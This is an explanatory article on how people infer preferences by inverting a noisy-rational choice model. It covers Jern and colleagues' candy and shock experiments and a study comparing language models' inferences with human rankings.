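# Human observers and language models sharing the assumption that others act rationally

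## Predicting choices and reading preferences from them

People infer what someone wants from a choice by assuming that the choice served that person's aims. Language models given the same choices draw nearly the same conclusions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the inferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a rank correlation of up to 0.97 with people's, where 1 means identical orderings. They conclude that people and models both assume that humans are more rational than they are.

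The assumption that others act rationally is part of folk theory of mind, the mostly unstated model people use every day to explain and predict one another's behavior from beliefs and wants. People find it hard to stop using this model. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel made an animation of a few simple moving shapes, and most viewers see characters with goals and emotions, as Alan Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* recounts. Cognitive scientists have since expressed the model as equations, so researchers can ask exactly how much rationality an observer assumes, and what kind.

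### From wants to choices and back

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is ordering a boxed lunch. She can choose an eggplant sandwich with a cookie, a turkey sandwich with a slice of cake, or a tuna sandwich with an apple. Someone who knows that Alice likes eggplant best among the sandwiches and cookies best among the desserts can easily predict her order. A model that predicts a person's choice from their preferences and options is called a forward model.

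An observer at the next table is usually in the opposite position and can see the menu and the order but not the preferences behind it. To infer them, the observer uses an inverse model, which runs the forward model backwards to find which preferences would have led to this order. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that anyone who wants to help or work with another person needs a forward model to anticipate what the person will do and an inverse model to find out what the person wants.

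Inferring preferences from a choice is much harder than predicting a choice from preferences, because many different sets of preferences would have led Alice to order the same lunch. She may love eggplant, she may dislike turkey and tuna, or she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the sandwich. The observer cannot tell which from the order alone, and also needs assumptions about how preferences lead to choices and what people tend to like.

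### The noisy-rational rule

Start with how preferences turn into choices. Give each item a utility, a number for how much Alice wants it, and let the utility of a box be the sum of the utilities of its contents. The simplest forward model would have Alice always take the box with the highest total. Most researchers use a softer version, a noisy-rational model, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. Its usual form, which goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974, is

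P(option j) = exp(b·U_j) / Σ_k exp(b·U_k)

where U_j is the utility of option j, the sum runs over all the options, and b is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the better option wins.

Suppose the eggplant, turkey and tuna boxes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Alice. At b = 1, she takes the eggplant box 67% of the time, the turkey box 24% and the tuna box 9%. At b = 5, she takes the eggplant box more than 99% of the time. As b approaches zero, the probability that she takes each box approaches one third, regardless of her preferences. As b approaches infinity, the probability that she takes the best box approaches one, split equally if boxes tie for best. For any positive b, she is more likely to take a better box than a worse one.

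The formula uses b only to multiply utility, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling b. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether Alice has strong preferences and chooses erratically or has mild preferences and chooses consistently. A modeller has to fix the scale, and Jern and colleagues do so by leaving b out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Jern and colleagues take it to represent factors that the observer cannot see. For example, a person choosing between candies may be counting calories, want variety, or hate waste. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) attribute it to the chooser, whose estimates of the options' values are inexact. She therefore chooses reliably between options of very different value, but less consistently between options of similar value.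 On either interpretation, a single value of b is unlikely to suit every choice. Few people offered $10 or $20 would ever take the $10, and Jern and colleagues think it unlikely that people would expect anyone else to.

The rule is also known to fail in some cases because it makes the relative probability of two options depend on those two options alone. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and a blue bus is added that differs only in its paint. We would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, but the formula gives each option a probability of one third. An observer who used the formula to infer preferences from choices would therefore credit a driver with a stronger liking for driving merely because the buses came in two colours. Other forward models avoid this problem, and the general method of inverting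 a forward model does not depend on this particular formula.

### Running the rule backwards

The tool for the inversion is Bayes' rule:

P(u | c) = P(c | u) × P(u) / P(c)

Here u is a full set of utilities and c is the observed choice from a known menu. P(u) is the prior, which is how probable the observer considered those utilities before seeing the choice. P(c | u) is the likelihood, which comes from the forward model. P(c) is the probability of the choice averaged over all the preferences the chooser might have had. P(u | c) is how probable the observer should consider the utilities after seeing the choice.

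Suppose the observer considers only three possibilities: Alice loves cookies, she loves eggplant, or she has no preference. Cookies are more popular than eggplant, so the observer starts with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. Let a loved item have utility 2 and everything else 0, with b = 1. Alice would take the first box 79% of the time if she loved cookies or if she loved eggplant, and 33% of the time if she had no preference. After she orders it, the probabilities become 56%, 14% and 30%. She is still four times as likely to love cookies as eggplant, because both hypotheses predicted the order equally well.

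If every box contains a cookie, a cookie lover no longer has any reason to favour the first one, and the same order raises the probability of eggplant from 10% to 21%. The increase is larger when the observer assumes a higher rationality parameter b, meaning that Alice chooses more reliably. A single lunch would raise the probability to 25% if b were infinite, while if b were zero it would stay at 10% however many lunches the observer watched.

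P(c) also matters, as an example in *Social cognition* shows. Rue chooses a peach, an apple and an orange over a banana. Jules chooses a peach over an apple, an orange and a banana. If every fruit is worth 1 to both of them, Rue's choice has a probability of 0.881 and Jules's has a probability of 0.119. If a peach is worth 4 and the other fruits are still worth 1, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.731. Rue's choice is likely whether or not she especially likes peaches, so it is weak evidence of how much she likes them. Jules's choice is hard to explain unless she is very fond of peaches or, as the chapter also notes, made a mistake. How seriously an observer takes the second explanation again depends on b.

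### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists described such inferences long before they had inverse models. Attribution theory, the study of how people explain one another's behaviour, goes back to Heider and Harold Kelley. In 1965 Jones and Davis contributed one of its best-known principles, that a feature of the chosen option is most informative when the other options lack it. The eggplant in Alice's box is informative because no other box has eggplant. Jern and colleagues object that theories of this kind offer no complete list of principles and no way to decide when two of them conflict. An inverse model needs no such list, and the principle of Jones and Davis follows from its forward model.

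Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, extended the approach from single choices to sequences of actions. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. They also drew on a simpler version from Gergely and colleagues' research on infants, the teleological stance, which links actions to goals and surroundings without referring to beliefs. Their formal model used the noisy-rational rule, with β as the rationality parameter. In their first experiment, sixteen participants watched "aliens" move through simple mazes. Whenever the film paused, they rated which of three marked goals each alien was heading for. When an alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants gave lower ratings to the goal just beyond the gap, since an alien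 heading there would have gone straight through. The same detour did not count against that goal when the wall was solid. The ratings, including this difference, closely followed the inverse model.

In their naive utility calculus, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people, from early childhood on, expect others to maximise rewards minus costs. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds saw a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. Although the puppet had taken each treat once, the children judged that it preferred crackers. The mathematics resembles classical economics, and in *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths, Xu and colleagues (2014) took their model of children's inferences directly from economics. But Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people think others act, not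 how people actually act. They compare it with intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but accurate enough for everyday use.

### Three things that "assuming people are rational" can mean

If the everyday theory can differ from real behaviour, it matters exactly what the theory assumes. "Rational" is imprecise because it covers three assumptions, and an observer can make one without the others.

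The weakest assumption is that choices serve aims at all, so that what Alice orders has something to do with what she wants to eat. It would be false if she shut her eyes and pointed at the menu. In the rule, it requires only that b be greater than zero. Every inverse model needs this assumption, because without it nobody could infer anything about Alice's preferences from her order.

Assuming that there is little random noise is a much stronger assumption. Alice still likes the eggplant box best, and the boxes are still worth 3, 2 and 1 to her. In a hundred lunches, she will take her favourite about 67 times if b is 1 and about 99 times if b is 5. If b is 1 but the observer believes it is 5, the observer will start to doubt that she likes eggplant when she takes the turkey box, even though that choice was just random noise. Seeing more of her lunches partly corrects the error, because random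 noise has no direction and her most frequent order is still the one she likes best.

The remaining assumption is that no systematic bias pushes Alice's choices away from her preferences in a consistent direction. Suppose Alice still likes the eggplant box best and orders it whenever she orders a day ahead, but at the counter, with the cake in front of her, she takes the turkey box every time. Her choices serve an aim and contain no noise, but they are a bad guide to what she prefers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, name several sources of such departures, including false beliefs, poor planning and hyperbolic discounting, a pull towards immediate rewards that makes people's choices inconsistent over time.

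No value of the rationality parameter b can represent this Alice. For any positive b, the eggplant box would be her most frequent order, but she never buys it at the counter. An observer who allows for noise but not for bias will conclude that she prefers turkey and cake, and will become more confident of this with each further lunch.

To call a pattern of choices a bias, we need some other evidence of what the person prefers. Alice's counter orders alone can't rule out that she really does prefer the cake when she is at the counter. In her case, the other evidence is the order she places the day before.

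A low estimate of someone's rationality may also reflect an incomplete account of what they want. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows her only one fixed goal has to treat her behaviour as noisy, with a low β. If the model lets goals change, it can explain the turn as a change of mind. If it also allows errands on the way to her final goal, perhaps she had just posted a letter. In both of these explanations her behaviour was orderly throughout, and the observer who thought it erratic had considered too few goals.

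Ho and Griffiths report that designers of interactive systems commonly assume human rationality "with some allowance for stochasticity", that is, for noise. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document biases, which are departures from rational choice in predictable directions. People transform probabilities and weigh gains and losses differently. An observer over-assumes rationality by expecting less noise, less bias, or less of both than people show. Participants in one of Jern and colleagues' experiments did not expect others to be perfect utility-maximisers, which is evidence about the noise they expect but leaves open whether they also expect bias.

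## How people infer a preference from a single choice

An inverse model specifies what an observer should conclude from a choice. To test whether people reach the same conclusions, Jern and colleagues gave each of 85 Carnegie Mellon University students 47 cards showing choices made by an imaginary person. For 43 students, the person had picked one of several bags of candy, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X. The other 42 students read that the person was in an experiment and had picked which set of electric shocks to receive. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for shock X.

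Coloured rectangles stood for the candies and shocks, so students could not guess from the cards whether one item was more popular than another. Students could give several cards the same rank if they thought the evidence was equal. Liu and colleagues later gave the same choices to language models. These choices allow a much more detailed test than earlier studies such as *The Child as Econometrician*, which compared a nearly identical model with children's inferences from 11 choices.

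### The 47 choices

The cards cover every possible choice among up to five items (A, B, C, D and X) that satisfies five rules:

- X is always in the option the person took.
- No two options on a card are the same.
- No item appears twice in one option.
- An item can appear in several options only if the person's chosen option contains it.
- If any item does appear in several options, all the options on the card hold the same number of items.

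The second and third rules keep the number of possible choices finite. The last two leave out cards that would add little information. For example, anyone who likes candy would take a bag with A and X over a bag with A alone, so that choice reveals nothing about X.

The chosen option has to include X because the students were ranking choices from weakest to strongest evidence of a preference for X, and rejecting X would have been evidence against that preference. Experiment 1 therefore covers only what people infer when someone accepts X.

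Jern and colleagues numbered the choices by the average ranking of the students who saw candies, so Choice 1 is the weakest evidence that the person likes X and Choice 47 is the strongest. Choice 1 has only one bag, which contains all five candies. In Choice 14, the person takes a bag with X, A, B and C over a bag with only D, which almost anyone would do to get more candy. In Choice 47, the person takes X alone and gives up a bag with A, B, C and D.

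### Choice 38, step by step

In Choice 38, a person chooses among three bags with one candy each and takes X over A and B. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to this person. Before seeing the choice, the observer thinks each candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Three candies with two possible values each make eight possible sets of preferences.

Take the case in which all three candies are worth 1. Its prior probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The noisy-rational rule, with the rationality parameter at 1, gives a person with these preferences a one-in-three chance of taking X. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.072. The observer does the same for the other seven cases and adds up the eight products to get P(c), which comes to one third. Dividing each product by one third gives the posterior probabilities:

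| Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of X | Prior probability | Chance of taking X | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.2160 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.2489 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0916 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0916 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.0447 |
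| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.0640 |

X is worth 2 in four of the rows, and their posterior probabilities add up to 0.556. After the choice, the probability that the person values X at 2 has risen from 0.4 to 0.556. The mean utility of X is now 0.444 × 1 + 0.556 × 2 = 1.56, up from 1.4.

### Four ways to rank the evidence

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a preference from one choice, but the students had to compare choices by different people. Jern and colleagues considered four criteria for comparing them.

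**Absolute utility** measures how much the person likes X. It is the mean utility of X after the choice, which is 1.56 for Choice 38.

**Relative utility** is the probability, given the choice, that the person likes X at least as much as every other item. This is true in five rows of the table: the four where X is worth 2 and the one where every item is worth 1. The probabilities of these rows add up to 0.77.

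**Likelihood** is the probability that someone who likes X at least as much as everything else would make this choice. Using it to infer a preference resembles a known shortcut in judging character, in which people consider how well an action fits a trait but not how well it fits the alternatives.

The **marginal likelihood** criterion is 1 divided by the overall probability of the choice, so more surprising choices rank higher. Research had suggested that children treat surprising choices as a clue to preferences.

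Relative utility combines the other two quantities with the prior. Before the choice, the probability that X is at least equal best is 0.616. For Choice 38 the likelihood is 0.418 and the marginal-likelihood score is 3, and 0.418 × 0.616 × 3 = 0.77. Likelihood and marginal likelihood each keep one part of this calculation and drop the other. Four of the choices show the effect, with all candies again worth 1 or 2. The last column is the students' average rank in the candy condition, on a scale from 1 to 47:

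| Choice | Option taken | Options turned down | Absolute utility | Relative utility | Likelihood | Marginal likelihood | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A and X | B and X | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 11.3 |
| 16 | A and X | B | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 17.9 |
| 34 | X | A | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 30.5 |
| 38 | X | A; B | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.00 | 37.7 |

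In Choice 11, the person gets X whichever bag they take, so the choice carries no information about X, and the mean utility stays at its starting value of 1.40. Choice 16 is slightly informative, because X may have made the first bag more attractive, but so may A or simply getting two candies. In Choice 34, only X can explain the choice, and in Choice 38, X was chosen over two alternatives instead of one. Ranking the four choices by absolute or relative utility gives this order, and the students ranked them the same way.

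The likelihood criterion ranks Choice 38 last. Someone who likes X best will take it less often when there are two other bags than when there is one, because the noisy-rational rule gives each extra bag some chance of being picked. This lowers the score for a preference for X, even though people who do not especially like X would also take it less often. Marginal likelihood ranks Choice 38 correctly but places the uninformative Choice 11 level with Choice 34 and above Choice 16, because it measures how surprising it is that the person took that particular bag, even when every bag contained X.

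### How well the criteria match people's rankings of candies

For the comparison with the students, Jern and colleagues let utilities take a continuous range of values instead of only two. They assumed that every candy's utility follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. They did not fit any parameters to the students' answers, and other means and standard deviations gave similar results.

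The average ranking of 41 students had a rank correlation of 0.98 with each of the two utility criteria, 0.74 with marginal likelihood, and −0.51 with likelihood. Jern and colleagues had excluded two of the original 43 students because their rankings were far from everyone else's.

The negative correlation comes from cases like Choice 47, where the person takes X over four other candies. Even someone who likes X best would hardly ever do this, so the likelihood is close to zero and the criterion gives its lowest rank to the choice that students ranked highest. In the single-bag choices, the person is certain to take X, so choices that reveal nothing get the highest possible likelihood. Marginal likelihood also fails to match the students' judgments, but in a different way. It gives the same score when each of four bags contains X and one other candy (Choice 7) as when the person takes X over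 A, B and C in separate bags (Choice 40), although the students' average ranks for these choices were 10.5 and 40.6. To match people's judgments, a model has to consider both how well a preference for X explains the choice and how likely the choice was anyway.

The absolute-utility criterion and the students differed most clearly on Choices 1 to 13. The criterion ties all thirteen because none is informative about X. The first five have only one bag, and the other eight have X in every bag. The students gave the single-bag choices average ranks between 4.2 and 6.3 and the others between 10.3 and 12.3. Jern and colleagues suggest that students grouped the single-bag cards together because the person had obviously made no choice. The instruction to order the cards as completely as possible may also have encouraged students to separate cards they would otherwise have tied. The error is limited,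 since all thirteen choices still came below the other 34 in the average ranking, as the model predicted.

The coloured rectangles also leave out much of what people know about real choices. Observers outside the laboratory have some idea of what is popular, perhaps partly from their own tastes. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced what they thought others felt about them, even when those others had voted differently. The model also adds up the utilities of the items in a bag, but real items, such as chips and salsa, may be worth more together than apart. If A and B go together, someone who takes a bag with A, B and X has given less evidence of liking X. The correlation of 0.98 is for a task in which such knowledge had no role.

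### Why the fit is weaker for electric shocks

Choosing X alone over A, B, C and D together is the strongest evidence of liking X when the items are candies, but it is weak evidence of a preference for X when they are shocks, because almost anyone would take one shock over four. Jern and colleagues modelled the shocks by setting the average utility to −4 instead of 4. The average ranking by 39 students (after three exclusions) had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the absolute utility model, 0.93 with relative utility, 0.59 with marginal likelihood and −0.28 with likelihood.

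The students agreed less with one another about shocks than about candies. On average, an individual student's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the group's average ranking for shocks, compared with 0.90 for candies. One likely reason is that "tolerance for X" can mean either how much the person tolerates X or whether the person tolerates X best, and these can differ. With candies, it makes almost no difference whether an observer asks how much the person likes X or whether the person likes X best.

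In Choice 14, someone accepts shocks X, A, B and C to avoid D. Hardly anyone would do this unless all four were quite mild, so absolute utility ranks this choice at the very top. But it doesn't suggest that X is milder than A, B or C, so relative utility ranks it much lower. The students gave it an average rank of 28.5 and disagreed about it more than about any other card in either condition. They gave their highest average rank to Choice 42, which relative utility also ranks first. In that choice, the person takes X when A, B, C and D are each available as a single shock.

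Jern and colleagues then grouped students with similar rankings. In one group of 10, the average ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with absolute utility and 0.85 with relative utility. In another group of 13, the correlations were 0.85 with absolute utility and 0.96 with relative utility. Neither criterion fitted a group of six well, and ten students did not belong to any sizeable group. The group sizes depend on the threshold for counting two rankings as similar, which Jern and colleagues chose to give the most informative grouping. Even so, the pattern suggests that much of the weaker fit comes from averaging over people who understood the question differently.

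It does not explain the students who fit neither criterion. Jern and colleagues point out that the model treats unpleasant items as pleasant ones with the sign reversed, whereas people treat gains and losses differently in their own choices. People may also do this when they reason about someone else's choices.

### Could simple cues explain the rankings?

An observer might reach similar conclusions without any model of how people choose. On a feature-based account, people infer a preference directly from surface features of the choice. For example, they infer a preference for X when someone takes fewer candies or gives up more. Older theories in social psychology, including Jones and Davis's, took this form.

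Jern and colleagues listed ten such features. Some are counts: how many items the person took, how many items and how many options they gave up, how many of the rejected options contained X, and how large the largest rejected option was (or, for shocks, how small the smallest was). The others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether X was in every option or was the only difference between them. The psychologist Darren Newtson had identified two in 1974, and Jern and colleagues brainstormed the rest. They combined the features in a linear regression, a weighted sum whose weights they fitted to the students' rankings. For their comparisons, they used the absolute-utility version of the inverse model.

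For candies, the regression could not match the average ranking better than the inverse model, even with all ten features. For shocks, it did so with only two. But the regression had an advantage, because its weights were fitted to the data and could capture chance patterns. Jern and colleagues therefore also tested it on choices held back from the fitting. Over 500 random splits of the data, its average rank correlation on these choices was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. A version of the regression that penalises large weights did better, with 0.85 for candies and 0.88 for shocks, so for shocks a well-designed combination of features came very close to the inverse model.

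Individual results also differed between the two conditions. For most of the students who ranked candies, the regression needed at least four features to match the inverse model, and for 13 of the 41 it could not match it even with all ten. For 21 of the 39 students who ranked shocks, a regression with a single feature fit better than the inverse model.

That last number probably overstates how often the inverse approach failed. A student who ranked the shocks by relative utility would count as a failure for absolute utility, even though both criteria use an inverse model. In an earlier report on the same data, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp matched each group of students with the criterion that suited it. The regression then needed an average of 6.0 features to do as well as absolute utility in one group and 3.9 to do as well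 as relative utility in another. The 21 students also did not share a rule, since five different features were each the best single feature for at least one student.

Jern and colleagues drew different conclusions from these results in their two reports. In the earlier one, they ruled out the feature-based account as psychologically implausible because it needed so many features. In 2017, they wrote that their analyses "do not discredit the feature-based approach" and listed its limitations instead. The later judgment fits the shock data better.

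The inverse model's good fit also doesn't show how people reach their judgments. Nobody thinks the students worked through every possible set of preferences for all 47 cards. The earlier report distinguishes between a model of which conclusions the evidence supports and a model of the mental steps that lead people to them. The experiment strongly supports an inverse model of the first kind, at least for candies. The report mentions sampling as one possibility for the mental steps, in which people consider a few sets of preferences the chooser might have and judge from those.

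### When two cues conflict

A list of features is least helpful when two of them support opposite conclusions, as happened in Newtson's own experiment. His participants read about two people who had each chosen how to spend a Friday night, with babysitting for a professor among the options, and judged which of them was more ingratiating. Newtson expected an observer to be surer of a person's motive when the chosen option had fewer other attractions, and when the rejected options had more. In one comparison, these two principles gave opposite predictions, and he had no way to decide between them.

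In Experiment 2, Jern and colleagues repeated an earlier researcher's six comparisons using candies and added two of their own. They showed each of 160 people recruited online one pair of choices. In one pair, Lee chooses a bag containing candies X and A over two other bags, one with B and C and the other with D and E. Rachel chooses X alone over C alone and E alone. The evidence conflicts because Rachel took fewer candies, which suggests that she likes X more than Lee does, but Lee gave up more, which suggests the opposite.

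Under the inverse model, Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of liking X than Lee's. If X has the highest possible value for Rachel, no other bag can be better than hers, but Lee could value X just as highly and still find B and C together worth more because he cares little for A. With the values and prior probabilities from Choice 38, the probability that X is worth 2 is 0.556 for Rachel and 0.545 for Lee. Participants also judged that Rachel liked X more, as Newtson's participants had, and their average rating agreed with the model in the other seven comparisons.

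These ratings are good evidence of which choice people find more informative, but not of how much more. The eight-point scale had no midpoint, so participants could not rate two choices as equally informative. The model also predicts a larger difference for some pairs than for others, but with only 20 people rating each pair, Jern and colleagues found no reliable differences between pairs.

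## Language models given the same choices

In April and May 2024, Liu and colleagues gave the 47 choices to five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). They asked the models the same question the students had answered, which was how strongly each choice suggests that the person likes candy X or tolerates shock X.

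### Turning pairs into a ranking

The students sorted all 47 cards together. GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues showed every model two choices at a time and asked which was the stronger evidence. One pass through all 1,081 possible pairs made one sample, which corresponded to one student. Four of the models completed 43 samples for candies and 42 for shocks, matching the original numbers of students. Claude 3 Opus, which was expensive to run, completed only five.

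One prompt describes a person who took a bag with one black candy and turned down a bag with one red, one brown, one yellow and one blue candy. It then describes someone who took a bag of yellow, black, red and brown candies because there was no other bag. The model must pick the choice that more strongly suggests that the person likes black candies. These are Choices 47 and 2 in the students' numbering, so the pair is an easy one. The prompt also includes a reminder that a person offered only one bag has to take it.

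For each sample, Liu and colleagues shuffled which colour stood for which letter and the order of the two choices, the bags, and the candies in each bag. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, and they may have learned from text that some candy colours are more popular. Over many samples, these tendencies should largely cancel out.

A choice scored one point for each comparison it won and half a point for a tie, although the instructions discouraged ties. Liu and colleagues sorted the choices by points to get the model's ranking, then calculated its rank correlation with the students' average ranking.

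Liu and colleagues ran every test with two kinds of prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model had to write only its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. A simple program then looked for the answer in the text. If it found none, the researchers asked the model to classify its own response.

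This procedure helps a model more than it may appear to. A student who has put card A above B and B above C can see that A belongs above C, but a model that compares each pair separately can contradict itself. Counting wins hides such contradictions and averages out mistakes. If a model found the stronger evidence in some pair only 60% of the time, the right choice would still win a majority of 43 samples about nine times in ten. The correlations therefore describe a model's average conclusions over a very large number of answers, and any one answer may be much less reliable.

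### How closely the rankings agreed

These are the rank correlations between each model's ranking and the students' average ranking:

| Model | Candies, chain-of-thought | Candies, zero-shot | Shocks, chain-of-thought | Shocks, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
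| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The values come from the paper's main results table, which conflicts with a few captions in the appendix. For example, the captions for Llama-3-8B repeat all five of Llama-3-70B's values, which looks like a copying error.

Every model agreed more closely with people when it wrote out its reasoning. With zero-shot prompting, Llama-3-8B's agreement was too weak to distinguish from chance. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's ranking for candies had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' group ranking, higher than the average of 0.90 between one student's ranking and the group's. GPT-4o's ranking also combines many samples, and two averages usually agree better than an average and an individual, so the higher correlation does not make GPT-4o more typical of the students than a student is.

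When GPT-4o ranked candies zero-shot, its ranking instead correlated more strongly with marginal likelihood (0.77), which ranks choices by how surprising they are, than with people's ranking (0.65) or either of the two utility criteria (about 0.6). Liu and colleagues suggest that models without room to reason may use this simpler criterion as a substitute. The models may also simply be counting bags. When every bag holds one candy, the marginal-likelihood score is the number of bags, so counting them would produce much the same correlation. The pattern disappears for shocks, where GPT-4o's zero-shot ranking had a correlation of only 0.24 with marginal likelihood.

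Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a language model's response. For the 47 choices, Liu and colleagues report only one wording of each kind of prompt. They did check whether other settings and other descriptions of the chooser changed their results, but only in a separate experiment in which models predicted people's choices between gambles.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

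The students' results were public long before 2024. Jern and colleagues first published the task in 2011. Their 2017 article includes a complete table of the average rankings, and they put the data and materials on GitHub. Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* works through similar inferences with code.

Liu and colleagues accept that the models may have trained on the original data, but argue that this could not have helped because the paired format, the shuffling and the rewritten prompts made the task too different from anything published.

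This is a good argument against simple copying. No published table lists the answer to a question about black candies and a lone bag. To use the students' average ranks, a model would have to translate the colours back into letters, find both choices among the 47 and compare their positions. In zero-shot prompting, it would have to do all this without writing out any steps.

A model might have learned from these articles, or from any economics textbook, that giving up a lot for one thing is a sign of wanting it. It could apply that principle to candies of any colour, so shuffling would not prevent this. Most people would call this understanding rather than cheating, but some of the agreement would then come from training on text about research into how people make such inferences.

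Comparing models with people on new choices, using new human rankings, would largely settle whether their agreement depends on the published ranking. The five rules behind the 47 cards leave out many choices, such as those in which the person turns X down or picks among more than five kinds of candy. If a model's agreement with people depended on the published ranking, it should drop sharply on such choices.

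### Closer to people than to the rational model

The language models' rankings were usually closer to the students' than to either version of the inverse model. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's ranking of candies had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' ranking, 0.95 with absolute utility (how much the person likes X) and 0.94 with relative utility (whether the person likes X best). For shocks, the three correlations were 0.87, 0.68 and 0.74. Five models, two kinds of item and two kinds of prompt give 20 such comparisons. The correlation with the students was the highest in 19 of them and tied with relative utility in the other, where Claude 3 Opus ranked candies with chain-of-thought prompting.

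If GPT-4o and the students had each followed absolute utility with unrelated errors, their rankings for candies would have had a correlation of about 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, the product of their separate correlations with absolute utility. The actual correlation was 0.97. For shocks, the same calculation with relative utility gives 0.74 × 0.93 = 0.69, and the actual correlation was 0.87. GPT-4o and the students must therefore have departed from the criteria in some of the same ways.

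A partial correlation measures how much agreement between two rankings is left after removing what both share with a third. If M is the model's ranking, H the human ranking and R the ranking by a rational criterion, it is

r(M,H without R) = [r(M,H) − r(M,R) × r(H,R)] / √[(1 − r(M,R)²) × (1 − r(H,R)²)]

A value of zero would mean that the criterion accounts for all the agreement. For candies and absolute utility, the top of the fraction is 0.97 − 0.931 = 0.039 and the bottom is 0.062, which gives 0.63. The table shows all four cases for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting:

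| Items | Criterion removed | GPT-4o and people | GPT-4o and criterion | People and criterion | Partial correlation | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies | Absolute utility | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| Candies | Relative utility | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Shocks | Absolute utility | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Shocks | Relative utility | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 to 0.78 |

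Liu and colleagues published the correlations to two decimal places, and the last column shows the range of results that this rounding allows. The range is wide for candies because the numerator and denominator are both very small. Rounding affects the shock results much less. The other models show the same pattern for shocks after removing relative utility, with values of 0.47 for Llama-3-8B, 0.50 for Llama-3-70B, and 0.64 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo.

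The agreement is real, but the prompt's reminder about single bags may explain some of it. The students separated the five single-bag choices from the other eight uninformative ones, which absolute utility does not do. Liu and colleagues say they carried over clarifications from the students' instructions, and the reminder could easily lead a model to separate the two groups too. If GPT-4o separated them completely, that alone would account for roughly two-fifths of the agreement on the candy choices that absolute utility leaves unexplained.

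When the choices involve shocks, the question is ambiguous, and the students seem to have split between the absolute and the relative reading. The partial correlation controls for only one reading at a time. A model that mixed the two readings as the group of students did would therefore still agree with the students after either one was controlled for, even if it applied each reading perfectly. Controlling for both would require the correlation between the two criteria, which the table of results does not include.

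### Why people and models might agree

Perhaps people and models agree because both get the answers right. If the candies are interchangeable and everybody likes candy, some choices are better evidence than others, and any two competent observers should rank them in much the same way. Their agreement would then tell us little about any theory of mind they share. This explains most of the result for candies. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's correlation with absolute utility from 0.59 to 0.95, and its agreement with people also rose. The explanation fits the shock results less well, because GPT-4o's ranking there was closer to the students' ranking than to either version of the right answer.

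GPT-4o also makes elementary mistakes when inferring preferences from choices. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), language models learned that humans had chosen 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas". This is weak evidence that the humans preferred Tenits, since someone indifferent to the currency would also take the larger amount. ChatGPT-4o still inferred a preference for Tenits in every query. The models' own choices then leaned towards the currency the humans had taken, almost as strongly as when the humans' preference was genuine (an effect size of 0.72, compared with 0.82). An inverse model would have allowed for the extra two units. Whether this error distinguishes models from people depends on how often people make it.

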